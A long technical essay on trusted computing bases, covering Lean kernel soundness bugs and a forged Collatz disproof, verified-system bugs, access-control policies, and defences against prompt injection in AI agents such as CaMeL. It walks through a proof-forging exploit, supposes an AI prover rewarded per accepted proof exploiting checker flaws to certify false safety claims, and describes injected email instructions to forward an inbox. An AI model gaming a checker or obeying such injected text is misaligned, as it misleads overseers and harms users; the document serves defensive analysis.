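Most of the code in a proof assistant helps people write proofs. It fills in missing details, searches for steps, and runs *metaprograms*, which users write to build proofs automatically. In Lean, this code is supposed to be untrusted, because a small core called the kernel (not an operating system kernel) checks the finished proof. The TCB for the requirement "every accepted theorem follows from the axioms" is the kernel and whatever it runs on.

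The de Bruijn criterion is the rule that a small checker should guarantee all the mathematics in a system. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) found that many provers have no such core, while HOL Light has one of only several hundred lines. Coq's kernel is much larger, at about 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 of C according to *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021). At the first section's assumed rate of 0.5 flaws per thousand lines, a 500-line kernel would have a 78% chance of containing no flaw, and a 30,000-line kernel would have about three chances in ten million.

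The difference in size comes partly from Coq's richer logic. HOL Light derives the rules for new data types from simpler principles, using code outside the kernel. Coq and Lean build those rules into their kernels, and at least two of Lean's eight flaws were in the rules. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* quotes an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, a figure from before people began using AI models to look for bugs.

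*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a *soundness bug* as one that lets someone obtain a kernel-certified proof of False. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of False can be turned into a proof of any statement, including that a program never leaks a password.

### Checking the checker

One remedy is to prove the kernel correct. The Candle project did this for HOL Light, but *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) reported that nobody had managed it for logics like those of Coq and Lean after thirty years of effort. The correctness of these kernels depends on many properties of the logic, which have to be proved first. *Lean4Lean* (2024) verified parts of a Lean kernel and uncovered one soundness bug.

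Writing a second checker takes less work. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) reports that programmers found four ways to prove False in the original Mizar proof checker while rewriting it. Lean can export a finished proof to a file, so a user can run several checkers on it. The main outside checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

If two checkers each had a 5% chance of accepting a particular wrong proof, and their errors were independent, the chance that both would accept it would be 1 in 400. An event in July 2026 cast doubt on that kind of calculation.

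### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly old version of nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the kernel bug as issue 14576.

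Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote a postmortem, long excerpts of which appear in a post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug affected *nested* types, in which a new type appears inside an existing one. For example, a programmer can define a tree as a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles this by generating a special version of "list" that holds only trees. The attack went roughly as follows:

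1. The attacker chooses a container type with an extra parameter that none of its contents use.
2. The attacker defines a new type nested in this container, and puts a malformed expression in the place of the unused parameter.
3. The kernel generates its special version of the container. Nothing in it uses the parameter, so the malformed expression disappears.
4. The kernel checks the special version and finds no error.
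5. The attacker uses the new type, which still contains the malformed expression, to prove False.

The malformed expression reads a field from one kind of record as if the record were another kind, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Lean normally catches this before the definition reaches the kernel, so the attacker needs a metaprogram that passes the definition to the kernel directly. An hour after Gopinathan's report, the developers had a fix that makes the kernel check the unused argument too.

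nanoda did check that argument. But until about a week before the report, it did not verify which kind of record a field access referred to, so it accepted the malformed expression. Since Lean's kernel never looked at the expression, the proof could contain whatever would fool nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that a forger could combine the Lean bug with unrelated bugs in other checkers in the same way.

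Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered because models had become strong enough to find them.

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, concluded that an independent recheck had not been sufficient. De Moura was more hopeful in his postmortem, arguing that independent checking still works as long as users keep both checkers up to date, since the attack needed two distinct bugs. The latest version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof on the day it appeared. But updating protects users only from reported bugs, and a forger has no reason to report the bugs they find.

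The one-in-400 figure applies to a proof that is wrong by accident, which would have to trigger both bugs by chance. A forger searches for a proof that triggers both, so the risk depends on whether both checkers have an exploitable bug. If each independently has a 30% chance of having one (an assumed figure), there is a 9% chance that both do. Copied code raises the risk further. The checker lean4lean also had bug 14576, because its code for handling these types was ported from the official kernel.

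### Eight flaws in a month

The Lean developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. It checks the proof separately from the metaprograms that built it, which could otherwise tamper with the running kernel. For each flaw, the table shows which outside check would have stopped a forger who knew of it. The table draws on the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

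| Flaw | Fixed in | What would have stopped a forger |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variables allowed in some definitions | 4.32.1 | comparator |
| Unchecked argument in a nested type | 4.32.2 | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Failure to recognise that a type might be a proposition | 4.33.0 | nanoda |
| Names that clashed with the kernel's internal names | 4.33.0 | comparator |
| An error in the system for combining files | 4.33.0 | comparator |
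| Inconsistent answers about whether two expressions are equal | 4.33.1 | nanoda |
| Unclear cases treated as "not a proposition" | 4.33.1 | Probably lean4lean; nanoda accepted the false proof |
| Overflow in the count of references to an object | 4.33.1 | nanoda |

People used AI to find at least five of the eight flaws. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the one fixed in 4.32.1, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the last three in the table. De Moura commented that "this is going to keep happening," according to Brossard.

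The flaw involving equal expressions was subtle. The kernel's equality test never accepts two different things as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize a true equality. It could confirm that a = b and b = c, yet fail to confirm that a = c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so it would correctly accept a = c after confirming the first two equalities, but reject it if it had not checked them first. An attacker could exploit this to make the kernel generate two conflicting rules for a data type and derive False from them. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, official versions as far back as 4.28.0 accepted one such proof, while other kernels rejected it. The developers fixed the flaw by making the kernel remember only the exact pairs it had compared.

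The overflow was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The runtime counts the references to each object so it can free the object's memory when none remain. The counter had 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push it past its maximum, much as Guninski had done with text lengths in qmail. The runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using, and the attacker could turn this into a proof of False.

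The kernel also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, and some of Lean's official Linux releases used an old version whose bugs could make Lean accept incorrect results. Lean now requires a newer version and limits the size of the numbers the kernel computes. The limit resembles Qualys' patch for qmail, which capped memory requests.

The count of eight flaws in a month mainly reflects how hard people were looking, as with OpenSSL after Heartbleed, and does not mean that Lean is a hundred times worse than Coq. Some of the fixes came from the developers' own review after the Collatz episode. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) states that the three flaws OpenAI reported require a deliberately constructed input. A mathematician who checks only their own work is unlikely to trigger one by accident.

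### Do checkers make the same mistakes?

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that tests proof checkers. In late November 2026 it ran 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs and about 150 valid ones. The current official kernel and nanoda rejected every invalid proof, but nine other checkers each accepted at least one.

Those nine checkers wrongly accepted proofs 29 times in total. Six of them accepted the same proof, which involved nested types. If the errors had been scattered at random over the 97 proofs, even three checkers would seldom have accepted the same one. Some of the six are variants of each other, but they appear to come from four separate projects. Programmers who work separately evidently make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the logic.

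Other mistakes are specific to one checker. An exported proof includes rules for reasoning about each data type, and the checker should work out the correct rules itself and compare them with the supplied ones. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, nanoda once accepted a proof with a false rule for whole numbers. The test warns against comparing the supplied rules with themselves, which always succeeds.

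The false rule made every recursive calculation return its starting value. Lean defines m + (n + 1) as one more than m + n, starting from m + 0 = m, so under the false rule m + (n + 1) equals m, and 1 + 1 = 1. But the checker computes sums of specific numbers with built-in arithmetic, which gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the two results together prove False.

All 97 invalid proofs are already known, so a perfect score shows that a checker's developers have dealt with past mistakes, but it is little evidence about undiscovered ones. The table of Lean's eight flaws is better evidence about those, because nobody knew of the flaws in advance. An up-to-date nanoda combined with comparator would have stopped seven of the eight.

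### Errors around the kernel

Some proofs depend on calculations too long for the kernel to carry out step by step. A Lean command called `native_decide` compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the result as an axiom. This is much faster, but it adds the compiler and the runtime to the TCB. Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, does not accept proofs that use `native_decide`.

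The security company Trail of Bits exploited Lean's `native_decide` command to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the exploit to a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. The ordinary evaluator therefore proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it was not. The kernel had no error, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem showed that the proof relied on compiled code, which would have warned a careful reader.

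A research team ran into a related weakness in Lean while proving a theorem about matrix multiplication, a project that took about 478,000 processor-hours. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports that Lean finds compiled code by name without checking that it matches the current definitions. The team deliberately compiled a toy program from an outdated definition and obtained a proof of False. For the real theorem, they also produced a second proof in which the kernel performs every check.

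Errors in the runtime can also harm ordinary programs that someone has proved correct. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI model Claude would not know the code was verified, and had Claude attack it. Claude ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105 million runs they found no memory errors in the verified code, but they led to the discovery of two bugs elsewhere.

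A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either bug. The size recorded for its contents was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that 64 bits can hold. The part of lean-zip that reads this size had no proofs, and it passed the number straight to the runtime. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, which made the total wrap around to 23. It then reserved only 23 bytes and prepared to read an enormous amount of data into them. With a slightly smaller number, the addition did not overflow, and the program ran out of memory and crashed.

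As in the tests of CompCert, the bugs were outside the proofs. But the absence of memory errors in the verified part is weaker evidence for the value of proof than it seems, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. The theorem adds a guarantee that the output is correct, whereas the fuzzers mainly looked for crashes.

### What one flaw can certify

Several arguments for small checkers still hold. De Moura's postmortem describes bug 14576 as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic, and the developers could fix most of the kernel flaws by adding or tightening one check. Users can also recheck old proofs after a fix, which Brossard recommended to anyone who uses Lean proofs as evidence that a product is secure. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest checker needs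 about one minute.

Rechecking comes too late if a computer has already run a program because it accepted a forged proof. People noticed the Collatz forgery within three days largely because the problem is famous. A forged proof that a network driver never writes outside its own memory would not stand out among thousands of valid ones.

How much a flaw in a proof checker matters depends on who supplies the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's confidence in its checker still seems reasonable for proofs that people wrote in good faith over many years. But if developers reward an AI system for every accepted proof, the system can earn the reward for a false statement, which has no valid proof, only by exploiting an error in the checker or the code around it.

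Suppose a company asks such a system to prove 1,000 safety claims, 100 of them false. If the checker made random errors and accepted 1% of the false claims, about one would get through. A soundness bug is worse because it can be used to prove any claim. Once the system finds one that the company's checkers all miss, it can certify all 1,000 claims, and the company can't tell which 100 are false.

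## Specifications, policies and configuration as new places for error

A proof checker with no bugs will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Designers who shrink the trusted code have to write down what the remaining code should enforce. A natural objection is that this only moves complexity, and the mistakes that come with it, from programs into documents and settings.

Who has to fix these mistakes depends on where they are. Suppose a hospital wants only the staff treating a patient to read that patient's record, and it buys a record server whose developers have proved that it meets its specification. If the specification covers opening a record but omits search results, which show extracts, the error is in the specification and affects every hospital that uses the server. If the specification is right but an administrator lists the whole billing department as treating the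 patient, the error is in the *policy*, the particular rules that the server correctly enforces. If the list is right too, but somebody has left the server in a test mode that logs forbidden requests but allows them, the error is in the deployment settings.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar and found 16 bugs. These research prototypes have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of data on several servers so that the service survives a crash.

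| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed if a client's request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |

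None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the difficult rules by which servers keep their copies consistent, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for one. When they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the totals are not comparable, but it is still impressive that none were found in the verified protocols.

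One bug came close to being an exception. Verdi's developers wrote a function in Coq, proved it correct and translated it automatically into OCaml. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the translated function ran out of stack memory and crashed. The logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. Similarly, qmail's security depended on a memory limit that its code did not check.

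All 11 bugs in the connecting code involved a mismatch between what the verified part assumed and what the connecting code did. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the text of the first, because the unverified code separated commands with line breaks and did not check for line breaks in the client's text. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no bugs of this kind. lean-zip's bugs were in a similar place to Verdi's, an unproved parser in front of proved code.

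IronFleet's specification error is more instructive, because it shows that even experts can disagree about what a verified system guarantees. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so a server should recognise duplicates. Otherwise a client's request to add 1 to a counter may add 2. IronFleet's code did recognise duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count it as a bug, because they understood *linearizability*, the consistency property they had proved, not to require duplicate detection. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

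Fonseca and colleagues attribute the protocols' clean record to redundancy. In verified code, unlike in unverified code, a mistake survives only if the specification or the tools have a matching gap. But the mistakes may be related, as with two proof checkers, because a developer who forgets about duplicates in the specification may also forget about them in the code.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

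Researchers measure AI provers on benchmarks, which are sets of mathematical problems translated into a formal language such as Lean. Each translation is a specification. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used benchmarks. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate that the translated statement was unprovable or trivial.

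Neither number is an error rate, because the audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks and so counted some problems several times, and many of the 4,833 findings are only warnings. ProverBench alone accounts for 208 of the 398 certified faults. Most of those probably come from declaring the statement to be proved as an axiom, which lets a prover "prove" it by citing it.

Other faults come from Lean's arithmetic. To keep every operation defined, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 as 0. A translator might write that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers, as in school algebra, but this is false in Lean when a = 2 and b = 3. In a problem from the CombiBench set, the translator wanted N to be the shortest period of a sequence and wrote that no smaller number is a period. But zero always satisfies Lean's definition of a period, so the condition contradicted itself, and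 a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

Faults like these can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Formal statements that are weaker than the original problem can raise scores instead. An AI system called Aristotle "solved" problem 124 in a well-known list by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was easier than the question Erdős had meant to ask.

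Reviewers of specifications make mistakes too. The audit's main example of a missing condition is an exercise about vector spaces, whose Lean version omits the textbook's requirement that the space have finite dimension. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this requirement essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions because every subspace has a complement, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the textbook's. When GPT-5.2 reviewed problems with known faults, it caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

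Provers can also help find bad specifications. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build verified software, lets an agent submit a proof that a task is defective. The agent can prove that the reference program violates the specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that several requirements can be met separately but not together. These proofs catch specifications that are too strict, but they would not have caught IronFleet's, which was too loose and which many programs could satisfy.

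To find weak specifications, Fonseca and colleagues deliberately broke the program and checked whether it still passed verification. Their tool disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code until it rediscovered the gap about duplicates, which took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function. They also tried proving consequences of the specification and found that it allowed a single request to move a counter to any value, from which a developer can tell that the specification is missing something.

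### The confused deputy

A policy can go wrong even when every component follows its rules. In 1988 Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described a case from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The developers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in its own directory.
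3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system saw the compiler's licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler wrote its debugging output where the user had asked, and the operating system correctly enforced the compiler's licence. A proof that the operating system followed its specification would still have been valid. Hardy observed that the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler the licence.

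The obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose whether to use its own authority or the user's, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

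Capabilities solve the problem as they did for the mail server on seL4. The compiler holds one capability for STAT, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. Hardy reported that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. Hardy's company sold such a system, but his explanation is plausible.

Researchers took decades to define exactly what counts as a confused deputy. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. Proving that a defence works requires a definition of this kind.

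### Starting a seL4 system

On seL4, somebody still has to decide which program gets which capability. Engineers record these decisions in capDL (capability distribution language). A capDL file lists every object the kernel should create, such as threads, page tables and blocks of memory, and every capability each program should hold. In the earlier example of a camera driver and a display program, the file would give the driver read and write access to the picture and the display program only read access. For larger systems, engineers usually describe the components and their connections, and a tool generates the capDL file.

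The first process, called the initialiser, receives all the free memory at start-up. It creates the listed objects, fills in the page tables and capability tables, sets each thread's starting point and then starts the threads.

seL4's researchers have proved that a formal model of the initialiser, if it finishes, leaves the system in the state that the capDL file describes. They connected this proof to the kernel's own correctness proof. But it covers a model of the initialiser and not the code that actually runs, so this step has weaker assurance than the kernel has. A bug here could be serious, because the initialiser starts with authority over everything.

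Even a perfect initialiser would install a bad capDL description exactly as written, but a reviewer can work out from the file which programs could ever affect each other.

### A hundred thousand rules

SELinux, an access-control system in the Linux kernel, adds such a policy to an existing operating system. It labels every process and file, and denies each access unless a rule allows it. A typical rule lets processes with one label read files with another. Administrators and developers can group labels so that one rule covers many programs.

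Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CASPR*, counted 99,054 distinct rules in the standard policy of CentOS 7, a version of Linux for servers. With the groups expanded, the rules permitted about 173.5 million combinations of program label, resource label, kind of resource and operation, or roughly 1,750 per rule. At one minute per rule, a reviewer would need about 41 working weeks to read them all.

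The number of rules in a policy is a poor measure of how much it permits. Between the 2022 and 2024 versions of Ubuntu Linux, the number of rules fell by 60%, but the number of permitted accesses rose by almost 4%. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) describes a more extreme case in Android's version of SELinux. In one change, a Google engineer put every program in a group that could do almost anything, which cut the policy from 1,000 rules to 200 but raised the number of permitted accesses from 214,000 to 2,315,000. The change was a deliberate stopgap, and Google took about a year and a half to tighten the policy again.

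Rules also overlap. Im and colleagues found 23 rules that each let the same central process search system directories, so deleting one of them would not have removed that permission. Many of the rules did not mention the process by name.

The redesign of Android's media server is good evidence that complexity can move from code into policy. In 2015 a flaw called Stagefright let attackers run code in the server with a malicious media file. Google later split the server into several services with fewer rights, none of which could write ordinary files. The number of policy rules for media programs then rose sharply, because each new service needed its own.

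Phone manufacturers add their own rules. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *SEPAL*, extracted 595,236 such rules from 774 versions of phone software and trained a classifier on Google's policy to pick out the unusual ones. It flagged 7,111 distinct rules as risky or unnecessary. About 8% of the accesses that manufacturers had added in Android 7 were in this category, and about 18% in Android 9. A rule can differ from Google's without being wrong, but the researchers used flagged rules to take control of a phone's screen-lock password and to reach the camera without permission, and four of the seven manufacturers they contacted confirmed their findings. Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild*, had already identified common mistakes in manufacturers' policies for Android 5.0.

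One rule the manufacturer added let processes reach a vulnerable driver that Google's policy had blocked them from using. The rule enlarged the attack surface of code that was already faulty, although the manufacturer wrote no new faulty code. An imperfect policy is still better than none. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that the official policy in Android 8 could block almost half of kernel bugs.

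Deployment settings can undo a sound policy. A Linux flaw from 2019 let an attacker hijack one process through another. SELinux's `deny_ptrace` switch blocks this, but Xiao and colleagues report that it was off. Administrators can also make a label *permissive*, so that SELinux logs forbidden accesses but still allows them. The sample output in Red Hat's *Information Gathering Tools* lists 31 permissive labels and another 52 that are unconfined.

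Settings that are too strict also cause trouble. If an administrator moves a web server to an unusual port, SELinux may stop it from starting. A common response, described by Im and colleagues, is to feed the log of denied requests into a tool that writes rules to allow them. The new rules get the program working, but they may also allow things the program should never have tried.

### Proving properties of cloud policies

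Companies that keep data on Amazon's cloud write policies to control who can access it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues wrote in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that as customers combine more services, complexity is "increasingly moving into policies". Their tool, Zelkova, turns each policy into a logical formula about the person making a request, the action requested and the file. An automatic solver then determines whether one policy allows anything that another forbids.

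In their example, a lecturer wants students to read an exam, and teaching assistants to read both the exam and the answers. Policy X lists exactly these permissions. Policy Y lets anyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers:

X: a = read and ((p = student and r = exam) or (p = assistant and (r = exam or r = answers)))

Y: a = read and r is in the folder and not (p = student and r = answers)

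Zelkova can prove that X implies Y, so Y allows everything the lecturer wanted. But Y does not imply X, because Y also lets strangers read the class roster and the answers. A student could presumably get the answers by not logging in. A tester who requested the exam and the answers as a student and as an assistant would miss this error, because all four requests would give the right result. The solver would find it because it covers every possible request.

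Such questions can in theory be extremely hard for a computer to answer, but Zelkova answered 99% of them in under 160 milliseconds. Amazon ran it many millions of times a day.

The solver's answer can be wrong if its model of how the cloud behaves is wrong. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role called Ace in account 111 that tries to read photos belonging to account 222. The photo owner's policy admits account 111 without mentioning Ace, and account 111's policy lets Ace read the photos. Amazon allows the request because an account can pass its access on to its own users. But the owner's policy does not admit Ace on its own, so a tool that checked each policy separately and required both to admit Ace would wrongly report that Ace had no access.

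Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how Amazon's engine combines policies, then tested the model against the engine and the official documentation. Some of the unusual cases they found led Amazon to change the documentation, which customers rely on when they write policies.

A customer also has to know what to ask. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes a service that instead finds and reports who has access, so the customer can judge whether that was intended. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains how the service condenses a complicated policy into a few statements that a person can read.

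Alternatively, experts can define a property once for everybody. Amazon, for example, mathematically defines a "public" policy as, roughly, one that grants access to anyone outside a small set of named accounts, networks or users. Even such a definition is hard to get right. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), treating every internet address as a separate user can make a policy look public.

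### Is complexity conserved?

Some specifications are far shorter than the code they describe, so shrinking the trusted code can remove complexity rather than only move it. lean-zip's main theorem, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, takes about a line to state, however elaborate the compression method. Other specifications are much closer in length to the code. seL4's abstract specification had about 4,900 lines, compared with 8,700 lines of C, and in the proof checker that Appel and colleagues built, specification made up more than two thirds of the trusted lines.

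The difference seems to depend on the requirement. A specification can be short when it states a relation between a program's input and output, but it will be long when the requirement is itself a list of cases. A program that calculates income tax needs a specification about as long as the tax rules. SELinux's policy is long because each Linux program needs access to a different set of files.

Users may not have to read all of a long specification. Because seL4's researchers proved integrity from the abstract specification, a customer who cares only about integrity can concentrate on that theorem and the definitions it uses. Complexity moves, as it did when Google split the media server, but the amount is not fixed. In the three distributed systems, most of the bugs were at the boundary of the verified part, where the code and specifications typically totalled only a few hundred lines.

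Defenders of explicit policies add that people can at least inspect them. In 2004, somebody on the fedora-selinux-list mailing list reported that a sceptic had asked how anyone could be sure that 50,000 rules were correct. The reply was that a minimal Linux system had 130,000 files, each with its own permissions, and nobody could be sure of those either. SELinux does keep its rules together, so tools can calculate what a program may reach. It also supports assertions, which reject a policy containing certain dangerous rules, such as one that lets every program create the password hash file.

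This reply is good when a reader can recognise a bad rule by reading it, or when somebody has written an assertion against it. It is weaker for a policy like Android's, where the effect of one rule depends on 22 others, and for a Lean statement whose minus sign does not mean what a mathematician expects. It fails when the harm depends on the content of a permitted action, such as the content of an email that a policy lets an AI agent send.

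A review also goes out of date when the policy or the settings change. Amazon can run Zelkova again after every edit because most checks take a fraction of a second. Rereading CentOS 7's rules would take 41 weeks, which is too long to repeat each time an administrator installs a new program.

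## Restricting what AI agents may do with their outputs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a user's mail, search files or send money. Nobody can write a full specification of what such a model should do, let alone prove that the model meets it, so designers can treat the model as untrusted code. A small conventional program then decides which of the model's requests to carry out, much as OpenSSH's monitor process does for its unprivileged child process.

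### Instructions hidden in data

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to read only as data. For example, an email might tell the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and there is no reliable way to make the model follow instructions in the request and ignore those in the email, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

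Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of a command before adding the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works because SQL, unlike ordinary language, has a grammar that separates commands from data.

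Training models to resist injections has helped but has not solved the problem. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers who adapted to the defences got past most of them over 90% of the time. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in 99% of cases by the hundredth, so the model resisted some attacks consistently.

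Newer models do better on standard tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any outside protection. But those attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own automated attacker consistently got past the same model's defences.

### One email task in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. The *privileged* model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined* model with no tools reads that text instead.

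Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In Willison's account, CaMeL handles the request roughly like this:

1. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a fixed reminder to that address.
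2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for sending mail, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

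CaMeL's developers call the tags "capabilities", but unlike seL4's capabilities, they only record where a value came from and who may read it.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to Eve. The privileged model never reads the email, so the program it writes has no step that forwards anything. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return the wrong address. If it returns Eve's, the check in step 4 holds the message until the user approves it. Willison's original design had no such check, so Eve would have received the reminder. She would have learned only that there was a meeting tomorrow, because the privileged model wrote the reminder before the quarantined model read the email.

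### What a reviewer has to check

For the requirement "text in an email cannot cause the assistant to write to an address the user has not approved", a reviewer of this task has to check the following:

| Part | Number | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 1 | For each new version |
| Tool definitions: fetch mail, send mail, ask the quarantined model | 3 | When a tool changes |
| Policy rules: always allow fetching, restrict sending | 2 | When a tool or the user's needs change |
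| List of trusted addresses | 1 | When someone edits it |
| User approval | 0 or 1 | Each time the address is unknown |

The interpreter also depends on Python, the operating system and the processor. But nobody has to search the email for hidden instructions or work out how either model will react to them. If the interpreter asks for approval, the user only has to decide whether one address belongs to Bob, which requires knowing his address or looking it up.

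The tool definitions are few but need care, because they determine which data starts out as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues mention a similar system, FIDES, which treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. The labels are also wrong if the user pastes text from a hostile web page into the request, because these systems trust everything in the user's request.

A small change to the task makes approval much harder. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider a user who tells the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, drawn from the user's other recent emails. The sender is now supposed to influence what the assistant looks up. If the policy requires approval before private information is sent, the user has to read the whole reply and decide whether the sender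 should have each fact in it. Even a careful reader could miss a secret encoded in invisible characters.

Frequent requests for approval also make people careless. If a user wrongly approves 2% of malicious requests (an assumed figure), an attacker who can trigger 50 of them has about a 64% chance of having at least one approved. Automatic checks can reduce the number of approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that fixed rules outside the model reduced agents' reliance on human oversight, and that a planner that knew the rules reduced it further.

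### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | What it guarantees | What it gives up | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action list | Results of actions never reach the model, so text in them cannot influence it | Requests the developers did not foresee | The listed actions |
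| Plan made first | Untrusted data cannot add actions to the plan | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds | The user's request, and every planned tool with any input |
| One model per document | A hostile document affects only its own result | Tasks that require reading documents together | The check on each model's answer |
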